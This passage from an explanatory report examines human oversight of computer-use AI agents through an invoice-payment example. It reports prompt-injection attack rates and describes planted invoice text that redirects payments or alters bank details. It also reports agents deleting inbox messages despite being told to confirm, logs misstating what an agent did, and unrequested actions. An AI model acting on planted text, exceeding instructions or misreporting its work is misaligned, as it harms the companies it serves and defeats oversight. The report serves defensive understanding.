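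The adaptive test leaves out the newest models. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra faced only fixed attacks, and Opus 5 was not in the study. Given their results elsewhere, these four would probably have done better than the seven models it tested, but how much better is unknown.

In Anthropic's coding tests, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards and 12.8% with incoming text screened. All the successes without safeguards came when filters intervened and an older model answered instead. The attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This isn't a clean comparison of the two models, because the filters may have sent the most dangerous attacks to the older one.

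### Is the browser problem solved?

In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented the zero result as a possible end to what it called the biggest security flaw in AI agents. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. Auto mode cut the rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, and the rate then reached zero for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on attacks that professionals had written. An attack has to get past both parts of auto mode to do harm. If real attackers are mostly opportunists who reuse old text, an agent with these protections may go a long time without an incident.

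But The Decoder notes that the zero holds only with auto mode on, and that the rate for Opus 5 was 3.7% without it. The result covers a browser inside Anthropic's own products, and the attacks had been written for an older model. When Gray Swan improved its attacker for the coding test, the rate for Opus 5 was still 18.2% with incoming text screened, and at least one attack succeeded in every scenario. Nobody has published a comparable test of auto mode in the browser, with an attacker trained against the complete product, so the zero can't yet support the claim that the problem is solved.

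OpenAI's statement is also easier to defend because it concerns a guarantee, and no published method gives language models a guarantee as firm as the one parameterised queries give databases. The success rate of attacks can fall to almost zero without such a guarantee, as long as attackers don't improve faster than the defences. The furniture maker could reasonably accept a low rate without a guarantee for an agent that sorts emails and drafts ledger entries, because the clerk can still correct mistakes. But if the agent releases payments, a single successful attack could cost €4,180 or much more, and the outsider can try again with another invoice the next day.

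## What oversight do vendors, companies and regulators call for today?

Vendors want a person to approve an agent's consequential actions, and several advise customers not to let agents make payments at all. The law requires much less. European rules will require human oversight for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, but the list does not include entering invoices. The most relevant rule for the furniture maker's payment is that the person who enters a payment should not be the one who approves it, a rule that predates computers.

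### The invoice in Copilot Studio

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, most of the oversight depends on a page of settings. Whoever builds the agent at the furniture maker, probably the clerk, fills in that page. The settings below come from documentation Microsoft published in spring 2026, while the product was in preview, so details may have changed.

| Setting | What it controls | A sensible choice for invoices |
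|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task, in ordinary words | Enter and post invoices, then stop |
| Credentials | Whose access to the machine the agent uses; by default, that of the person who built it | The default, as long as she doesn't share the agent, because anyone who used it would act with her access |
| Access control | Which programs and websites the agent may operate; by default, all of them | The mailbox and the accounting system |
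| Human supervision | Whom the agent emails when it needs an answer | The clerk |
| Response time limit | How long it waits for the answer | One working day |

If the agent comes to an invoice with no due date, it pauses and emails the clerk a question, with a link to the run, a deadline and a box for her reply. If it needs permission rather than information, she types "Yes" or "No". If she doesn't reply, the run stays paused until the deadline and then stops, according to Microsoft. Stopping is safer when money is involved, but she still has to find out how far the agent got, because an invoice it had already posted looks like any other unpaid invoice in the ledger.

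Releasing the payment in step 6 is harder to guard. The clerk can instruct the agent to request approval first, but whether it does so still depends on the model. Microsoft warns that the model may request approval unnecessarily or fail to request it when needed, and that customers should not rely on these requests as a fail-safe or to enforce company rules.

The instructions can also weaken the check. Microsoft recommends spelling out actions such as submitting a form, and one of its examples adds that the agent need not ask for permission. Its sample instructions for invoice processing end with "no confirmation needed". The sample runs on a demonstration site, where a wrong invoice does no harm. But people copy samples, and a clerk who used this one for real invoices would be telling her agent not to ask for confirmation when she most wants it to.

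Microsoft says its tool is not intended for financial transactions, including the payment in step 6, or for recommending or scoring in areas such as hiring, healthcare and finance. On the same page, it reports that the tool succeeds at about 80% of web tasks and 35% of tasks in desktop programs. Those figures predate the newest models, but they help explain the caution. A furniture maker that follows the advice would let the agent enter and post the invoice but have a person make the payment.

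Choosing a reviewer is also difficult. Microsoft ties each run to the user who started it, and warns that a different reviewer probably can't see the agent's activity and so can't properly verify the request. An accounts manager would bring a fresh perspective, but she could receive an emailed approval request with little to base her answer on. The clerk has the context, but she would be checking an agent she built herself.

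Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a switch that makes an agent wait for a person's approval before it uses a particular tool, such as one that processes payments, regardless of its instructions. The person can approve the request once, approve it for the rest of the session, or deny it. The feature was due in September 2026, and the entry still listed it as in development at the start of that month.

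The switch applies to whole tools, and in Copilot Studio computer use is a single tool. If the furniture maker turned it on for computer use, the agent would presumably ask for approval once, before opening the invoice, and then click through all seven steps. To be asked just before the payment, the company would have to make the payment a separate step with its own approval. The combined workflows that Microsoft put into preview in May allow this.

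### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ask for

Anthropic's Cowork has three modes. In manual mode, Claude waits for the user to approve its actions. In auto mode, the one from the browser tests, Claude stops only when something looks unsafe. This is the default in the browser side panel. In the third mode, nothing checks Claude's actions, though it still asks before permanently deleting files, as it does in the other two. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends manual mode for sensitive accounts, for tools or sites the user hasn't tried before, and for anything hard to undo, such as sending messages or making purchases. In the invoice example, this would cover the payment and the email to the supplier.

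Anthropic warns that when Claude operates the screen itself, its clicks and typing bypass the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. Claude instead asks before it uses each application. Once the clerk has allowed the accounting program, her permission covers the "Release" button as well as the search box. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds but says this safeguard isn't perfect. The company also blocks trading and cryptocurrency applications by default and tells users to keep Claude out of banking applications.

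Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* advises against letting Claude work with financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or applications that contain other people's personal information. This advice would rule out much of enterprise software, including customer and personnel systems, whose records are almost entirely personal information. Anthropic doesn't yet offer this form of computer use on its Team and Enterprise plans, so the warning is mainly for individuals.

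Businesses can buy Claude's browser extension, which comes with controls for company administrators, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises against using it in work accounts with sensitive company data. Claude asks before it opens a financial site, and administrators can limit it to approved sites. Few companies are likely to buy a browser agent and then keep it away from all sensitive company data. If companies do use it with such data, the warning mostly establishes who is to blame, since Anthropic's guides state that users remain responsible for everything Claude does for them, including purchases and scheduled tasks.

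A company that builds an agent on Claude has to supply the approval step itself. Anthropic tells developers to have a person confirm decisions with real consequences, such as accepting cookies or completing financial transactions. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, similarly calls for a person to stay involved in high-impact actions. In a later version, OpenAI says that the developer's application owns the session in which the model works.

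OpenAI used to require more live supervision in its own products. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reported at the 2025 launch that ChatGPT agent, like Operator before it, required active supervision for email and refused bank transfers. On certain sites it worked only in a "watch mode". When a site asked for a password, the user took control of the browser, and the agent took no screenshots until the user handed control back, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

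OpenAI has retired that agent and replaced it with ChatGPT Work, which is for longer jobs and lets users follow its progress, answer questions and approve important actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* requires people who talk to the agent through their phone or browser to approve actions with the on-screen controls, because a spoken "yes" doesn't count. Company administrators can limit the sites and desktop programs the agent uses and decide when a person must confirm an action, according to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*. This moves part of the decision from the hurried clerk to an administrator, who can set one rule for the whole accounts department.

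Google has gone furthest in making user approval a contractual requirement. Its October 2025 developer documentation for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use describes a safety check that can mark an action as needing the user's confirmation. Google's terms forbid developers to bypass this step, for example by having the program confirm automatically. Google also advised against using the model for critical decisions, sensitive data, or actions where serious errors can't be corrected. For the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, it describes an optional confirmation setting.

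Vendors of business platforms differ in how specifically they describe human oversight. Salesforce's research department writes in *Beyond the Chat Window* that "even the smartest agent needs a supervisor", and promises tools for monitoring agents and enforcing each user's access rights, but doesn't specify which actions the supervisor should approve. Creatio, a smaller maker of customer-records software, describes a specific approval process in *Set up tool confirmation*. An administrator can require approval for a sensitive command, either for one agent or for every agent in the company, and the software sends the request to a suitable reviewer.

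### When nobody answers

People go to lunch, and the products handle an unanswered request in different ways.

| Product | If the person does not reply |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, computer use | The run stays paused and stops at the deadline |
| Creatio, tool confirmation | The agent receives a refusal and continues without that action |
| OpenAI Codex with GPT-6 Astra | The agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply, makes assumptions on minor points and waits on consequential decisions |

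Creatio's approach lets the agent continue with the rest of its work, which is useful when it has forty invoices to enter and only one needs approval. But the agent must correctly account for the refusal in later steps. If approval for the payment times out and the agent continues to step 7, it could email the supplier that the money is on its way. Stopping the whole run avoids this but delays the other thirty-nine invoices.

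GPT-6 Astra itself judges which decisions are consequential. It may treat a due date as minor and cause the company to lose an early-payment discount.

Automatic safety checks can also interrupt a run. If OpenAI's monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. If the company is running the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops instead, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The company therefore needs a person, or at least a program, to detect that the work has ended early.

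Too many approval requests are also a nuisance. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section for developers whose agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Whether people read the twentieth request of the day as carefully as the first is a separate problem.

### Runs with nobody watching

Microsoft recommends computer use mainly for unattended runs, in which the agent works with nobody at the screen. When Microsoft announced stored logins for this purpose, it told customers they did not need to "babysit" the runs.

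Reviewing records replaces some of the live watching. Microsoft produces a summary of each run with its duration, the number of actions and the number of times the agent asked a person for help. A company can keep these records for anything from seven days to indefinitely, and can store them without screenshots or in a minimal form. If the agent misreads €4,180 on an invoice as €4,810, a log without screenshots shows the amount it typed but not the amount on the screen. Seven days may also be too short, since a supplier's complaint or the monthly bank reconciliation could easily come later.

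OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent gave companies a compliance log of the conversations in which people assigned tasks, but the log left out the agent's individual actions. An auditor could have seen that a clerk asked for an invoice to be entered, but not what the agent clicked to enter it.

Microsoft presents planned pauses as another alternative to constant supervision. It offers a workflow step that stops and sends a question to named reviewers. Companies using this step decide in advance where the pause comes, so it doesn't depend on the model noticing that it needs help. When several reviewers receive a question, the first reply counts. This makes delays less likely, but a question sent to two people may be checked by only one.

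Anthropic is more cautious about unattended work. Cowork can run scheduled tasks in the cloud while the user's computer is off, but Anthropic tells users not to schedule anything that opens sensitive files, sends messages, makes purchases or is otherwise hard to undo. It recommends starting with summaries and checking the results after each run. Anthropic is stricter about screen control in its command-line coding tool. Its *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, from the spring of 2026, rules out non-interactive runs and requires a live session with a user.

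OpenAI's ChatGPT Work can start a task when a new email or team chat message arrives, and the usual approval requirements still apply. At the furniture maker, a supplier's email could start the agent at two in the morning. Someone outside the company would then choose both when the run starts and what the agent reads first. The approval requirement still protects the payment, as long as the agent asks for approval and somebody looks at the request in the morning.

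The vendors' recommendations are reasonably compatible if the company splits the invoice job by time of day. The agent can read invoices and draft entries overnight, because the worst likely outcome is a bad draft. The clerk reviews the drafts and pays the invoices when she comes in. This takes a few hours longer than a fully automatic run, which hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days.

### What companies do

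The most useful figures on company practice cover agents of all kinds, most of which work through code or named commands. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and several partner institutions, surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 cases in depth. It found that 68% of agents in use carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. For 74%, people were the main judges of the agent's work.

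Ten steps isn't many for an agent that works through a screen. The expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* took 493. The counts aren't equivalent, because a single click accomplishes less than a typical API command, but the survey suggests that companies limited their agents to much shorter runs than those in the benchmarks. The respondents were volunteers with working systems. The survey took place in 2025, when models were weaker, so companies may well allow longer runs now.

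Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used the company's own records. New users of its coding tool, Claude Code, gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every action and started stepping in when something looked wrong.

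The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other developers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These percentages are rough because Claude classified the actions from limited context and could not see every check that customers had built into their own software. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, with much smaller shares for back-office work, sales and finance. Programmers can usually undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file, so their habits are a poor guide to what an accounts department should allow. But they do show how quickly people stop approving each step when mistakes are easy to undo.

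For enterprise software, the evidence is mostly individual cases, such as Graebel's order entry and IBM's recruitment pilot. Dartmouth, a US university, tells users in its *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* to choose manual approval for sensitive accounts, new tools and actions that are hard to undo, which is almost exactly Anthropic's own list. Other organisations probably also borrow their rules from vendors, which would give the wording of a help page a surprising amount of influence.

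### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most explicit legal duty to provide human oversight of AI is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. It applies to "high-risk" systems. The providers of these systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

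- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except that two people must generally confirm a match when a system identifies someone by their face or other physical traits. Depending on the risk, either live monitoring with a stop button or an approval step could satisfy the article. Article 26 separately requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who receives a "Yes or No" email about a run she can't see would struggle to meet that standard.

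Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on how a company uses it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and assessing people's creditworthiness. It does not include paying suppliers, updating stock or answering most service-desk tickets. So the furniture maker's invoice agent falls outside Article 14, while an agent that ranks applicants' CVs would generally fall within it, even if both run on the same model and fill in the same kind of form.

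The furniture maker could also unexpectedly take on a provider's duties. Under Article 25, a company counts as the provider if it puts a general AI system that isn't high-risk to a high-risk use. Microsoft says its tool is not intended for scoring in hiring. A customer that used it to build a CV-ranking agent anyway could become responsible for meeting the design requirements in Article 14, as well as for supervising the agent.

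These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026 to delay them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it permits such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand that a human review the outcome. A job applicant rejected by software may have this right, whether the software is an AI agent or applies a simple formula.

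### Official advice on agents

Government guidance on agents is mostly voluntary. The article on prompt injection from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is expert advice that companies can legally ignore. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also voluntary, is joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks and not giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies have no product to sell, but their advice largely matches that of the vendors.

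In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standards that many companies follow voluntarily. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, recommends that organisations define and document how people oversee their AI systems and who is responsible. It was written before computer-use agents existed as products, and it does not specify where an approval step belongs. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it started an initiative on agent standards. This work has not yet produced a rule that covers the furniture maker's payment.

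Voluntary standards can still become binding. A customer may write them into a contract, an insurer may ask about them before it covers losses from fraud, and a court may use them to judge whether a company was careful. A company that lets an agent pay invoices against the vendor's written advice would have to justify that decision to any of them.

### Two people for one payment

Accountants solved a version of this problem long before AI by separating duties, so that no single person controls a transaction from beginning to end. One employee enters the invoice, another approves the payment, and ideally a third reconciles the bank statement. This gives a second person the chance to catch mistakes, and it means that an employee who wants to commit fraud needs an accomplice.

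Some organisations are more strictly bound to separate duties than others. US federal agencies must follow the government's internal control standards, under which managers are to divide authorising, recording and reviewing transactions among different people. NIST's security catalogue also lists separation of duties among the controls for federal computer systems of moderate or high impact. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must assess their controls over financial reporting every year under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act doesn't prescribe separate duties for each payment, but a company without them would need to show that something else prevents or catches serious errors. A small private furniture maker is probably subject to neither set of rules, but it may separate duties anyway because its bank offers a setting that requires two people to release a payment.

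An agent can undermine this arrangement without anyone noticing. If it works through the clerk's account, the accounting system records her as having entered the invoice. If she then approves the payment, the records show that she did both. The records look the same if the agent also clicks "Release", even though no person did either step. The software can keep the two roles apart only if the agent has its own account, with permission to enter payments but not release them.

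Even with separate accounts, the clerk may not be independent enough to approve the agent's work. She wrote its instructions, so any misunderstanding in them is hers too. If she told it to use the wrong date on every invoice, she may miss the error because the result matches what she asked for. A colleague would be a better approver for large payments. In a company with only one accounts clerk, her check is still a real improvement over the agent working alone, and the owner could review the larger payments before they go out.

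Software vendors now also offer AI that approves requests. Copilot Studio has approval stages in which a model makes the decision, and companies can add human stages where they want them. Microsoft suggests expense approvals as one of the first uses. A company could therefore have one agent enter an invoice and another approve it. This may not give the protection that separation of duties is meant to provide, because the second model may misread an invoice in the same way as the first. If it reads the same invoice, any text that an outsider planted there will reach it too.

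## How well do people catch an agent's mistakes?

In four studies published in 2026, people who approved an agent's actions or reviewed its finished work caught between 14% and 60% of the problems. Two of the studies used coding agents and none took place in an accounts department, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well the furniture maker's clerk would do. Still, they are low enough that a company shouldn't assume an approval step catches most errors.

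### What the clerk needs

The clerk can stop a bad payment only if she sees the fact that shows it is bad, understands what that fact means, and has the time and authority to stop the agent.

If an agent enters a €4,180 invoice as €4,810, the person approving it needs to see the original invoice next to the approval request to catch the error. The agent's own account may not help. In one trial described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent's log listed three items added to a food order when the cart held two, and the person supervising the agent believed the log. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), users can currently either trust a report that may be inaccurate or go through the record of the agent's steps themselves.

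People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they watch it work live. Many agents show their written plan in one panel and the screen they are operating in another. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

The person approving an action also has to understand what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to "post batch 0412" would be just as unclear to a clerk who doesn't know which invoices are in the batch.

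How much time a reviewer needs depends on the problem. She can compare two amounts in a few seconds. If the supplier's bank account has changed, she should phone the supplier, who may not answer until the next day. If the request expires in an hour, she only has time to compare the amounts.

A reviewer's authority depends partly on her manager. If he complains about every late payment, she will probably start approving doubtful ones. The agent also has to follow her instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

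### Reviewing finished work

The most direct evidence on computer-use agents comes from the last of three small experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers that an agent had found on the web, half of them wrong. They checked four of the answers with the usual log of steps and screenshots, and the other four with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

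Participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display helped them find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But it also raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, perhaps because a tidy checklist with green ticks looks convincing.

A review took nearly four minutes on average. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life, so busy staff at a company might do worse than 13 out of 24. But a clerk who has handled the same suppliers for years may do better than a stranger checking unfamiliar answers.

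In an earlier experiment in the series, reviewers often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, which may explain why people missed errors. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when shown a list of requirements, though the comparison is loose because the tasks also differed. The finding still fits the invoice case well. An agent can follow a sensible process, opening the right email, finding the right supplier and filling in every field, and still get one digit wrong. The clerk would do better to compare the entry with the invoice than to read through the log.

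In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, with a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants had the agent write six short functions. Two were correct, two had errors that made the automatic checks fail, and two had errors that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not prove the code was right.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so self-reported confidence would have been a poor way to identify failed reviews. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more errors.

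Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this carries over to accounting, a company should choose someone who knows its suppliers and ledger to check an agent's work over someone who is good with AI tools.

The study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. When a hidden error came directly after a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that this extra care may not last long. Participants improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results, though practice may explain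 some of the improvement. Telling reviewers which errors they missed last month would still take little effort to try.

A programmer can check code by running it on an example of her own, and a clerk has no equivalent check for an invoice. But a hidden error in code can be a subtle mistake in logic, which is harder to spot than a wrong amount that anyone can see by comparing both documents.

### Approving one action after another

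An approval request interrupts the clerk's other work and usually concerns something harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people who must click "approve" many times stop looking closely at what they are approving.

The largest body of usage data comes from the same product, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The percentage alone can't show that, because if 99% of the requests were harmless, an attentive user would approve 99%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. They may reject some plans because they have changed their minds, not because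 they have found an error.

Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

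This is the strongest published evidence that repeated approval wears people down, but it has some weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little at stake. People who reach their fiftieth request may also differ from those who stop earlier. Anthropic used the results to promote an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if the testers were half as careful as people with their own work at stake, the real catch rate would still be under 30%.

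Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. In 80 of the 290 file accidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of approval requests per session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial products, finds that the products often make users choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer they can barely influence.

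Yan tested people who don't work in software, which makes them more like the clerk. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They spent a total of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

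Not every approval of an unrequested action was a mistake. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of it. But about a third also let it read their private messages. Another 35 people could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. They blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions overall, yet they felt as much in control as the other participants. People seem to like being asked, whether or not they refuse.

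Research on aircraft and industrial plants found similar problems long before language models existed. According to Dissanayake and colleagues' summary of that work, people monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable, and they tend to accept its recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves, a tendency known as automation bias. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that a machine that takes over routine work also takes away the practice people need in order to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and argues that people are least prepared for the rare and unfamiliar cases in which their judgment matters most. For example, a clerk who types in forty invoices a day knows that the timber supplier never charges for delivery, but she may forget this after a year of approving an agent's entries.

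Programmers tend to approve every step at first, then switch to interrupting once they know an agent. Anthropic found that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who revise the agent's plan before it starts. Clearer instructions from the clerk could likewise prevent errors that she might later miss.

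### Five hundred approvals a day

Suppose a larger company's agents send one reviewer 500 approval requests a day, and she spends 20 seconds on each, or about 2.8 hours in total. If 2% of the actions are wrong, that makes ten errors a day. If she catches 70% of them, she still approves three.

Both the 20 seconds and the 70% are assumptions, and the studies suggest that they don't go together. At the eight seconds per decision in Yan's study, she would finish in a little over an hour. At the nearly four minutes that people took to review a computer-use agent's answers, she would need more than 31 hours a day. None of the studies found a catch rate as high as 70%:

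| Study | What people reviewed | Problems caught | Errors that would pass, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Everyday actions by a simulated assistant | 59.6% | 4 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers found by a computer-use agent | 54% | 5 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with hidden errors | 39% | 6 |
| Anthropic | A dangerous command among routine coding requests | 13.6% | 9 |

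The last column only applies each rate to the example, and a misread invoice may be easier or harder to spot than any of these problems. The errors the reviewer misses also won't be random. They will look like ordinary payments, whereas she will catch a payment of €41,800 to a supplier who usually bills a tenth of that.

The reviewer will also block some correct actions. In Yan's study, people who had to approve each action blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. At that rate, the reviewer would block 29 correct actions a day while looking for ten wrong ones, and someone would have to sort out the 29.

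Review works better if she checks fewer actions. Suppose 20 of the 500 actions release a payment, and she checks only those. At four minutes each, she can check them against the invoice and the stored bank details in 80 minutes. If 2% of the payments are wrong and she catches 70% of those, one bad payment gets through about every eight working days. The other 480 actions still contain nine or ten errors a day that nobody has reviewed. Most of these should be in drafts and entries that a colleague can correct later if someone checks them.

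### Is approval worth keeping?

Critics of human approval say it can't keep up with the number of agents companies are about to use. At a security conference in March 2026, Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said having a human in the loop is "just too slow" when the attacker is an AI agent (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*). Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, calls human oversight "impossible" at 5,000 operations per minute. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) expects companies to deploy agents by the thousands.

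A second complaint is that approval turns into a formality. SiliconANGLE (2026) warns that as automation grows, people handle only rare exceptions and problems go unnoticed. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, an interview with Tony Garcia, security chief of the financial technology company Infineo, describes tired reviewers who rubber-stamp whatever the AI produces. It suggests using other AI agents to pick out the work that needs a person's attention.

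Several of these critics have a commercial interest in their argument. Google Cloud sells AI and security services, and Okta sells the kind of automated access control it recommends. Their arithmetic is still sound. If a reviewer spent 20 seconds on each action, approving one minute of an agent's work at Okta's rate would take almost 28 hours.

Defenders of human approval reply that people need to approve only the few operations with serious consequences, not all 5,000. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an academic paper, recommends that companies decide in advance how to oversee actions such as money transfers, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders, and that high-impact actions generally require a preview or explicit approval. Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, argues that the approval must also be verifiable.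 According to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), security leaders at the Black Hat conference in August called for human oversight alongside separate identities and narrow permissions for each agent. Anthropic, despite its commercial interest in less oversight, also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The two camps are mostly talking about different work. DeSousa was describing defence against attackers who can break in within seconds, while a furniture maker has 30 days to pay an invoice. For payments, those who defend human oversight have the stronger argument about workload. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption when an automatic reviewer screens the agent's actions first, so it is technically feasible to keep the list of requests for human approval short.

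It is less certain that people review a short list more carefully. In a survey of software practitioners, 70.1% reported paying more attention when the work is important or risky (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). That figure is self-reported, and Yan's study suggests otherwise. One group in the study reviewed only 10 of the 18 requests, including all seven unrequested actions, because an automatic reviewer had approved the rest. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than people who reviewed every request. A session of 18 actions is too short to cause much fatigue, so the study doesn't show what happens over a working day. But it suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem, and that people can misjudge requests even when they get few of them.

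The timing of a check matters too. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared checks at selected points during a task with a single check at the end. To select those points, they weighed the time a check takes against the work the agent would have to redo if an error went undetected. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, which also reduced task time by 13.5%. The study measured speed and preference, not how many errors get past the checks. For the invoice, it supports checking the draft before the agent posts it instead of leaving all checking until the payment.

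Defenders of approval also argue that it makes someone responsible. If a clerk's name is on the payment, the company knows whom to ask about it, and she has a reason to look carefully. That works for 20 payments a day with the invoices attached. But if she has eight seconds for each of 500 requests, her name shows only that she clicked, and the company would be blaming her for errors that most people in her position would have missed.

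## Which controls limit the damage an agent can do?

If people miss many of the mistakes they are asked to catch, a company needs limits that work even when nobody notices anything wrong. A bank that refuses payments above €5,000 will refuse them whether the agent misread an invoice or an outsider planted text in it.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff, suggests asking what the worst thing is that an agent can finish before an independent decision is required. For the furniture maker's agent, that is a payment to a stranger if it has the clerk's full access, but only a bad draft if all it can do is save drafts. The guide distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends a closer look. In OpenAI's view, an advisory check should never be the only protection against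 something that must not happen automatically.

### An account of its own

Giving the agent its own account keeps its entries separate from the clerk's approvals and can also limit what it does. The furniture maker can allow that account only to read invoices and orders and save drafts. This is least privilege: an account gets only the permissions its task needs. If the agent clicks "Release" because of a mistake or planted text, the accounting system blocks the action.

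The company has to choose the agent's permissions carefully. Suppose the agent can't release payments but can edit suppliers' stored bank details. If an outsider gets it to change an account number, the clerk who pays that supplier's next invoice will send the money to the outsider, and the payment will match the company's records. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) explains that permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous together, and that reviewing them one by one will miss this.

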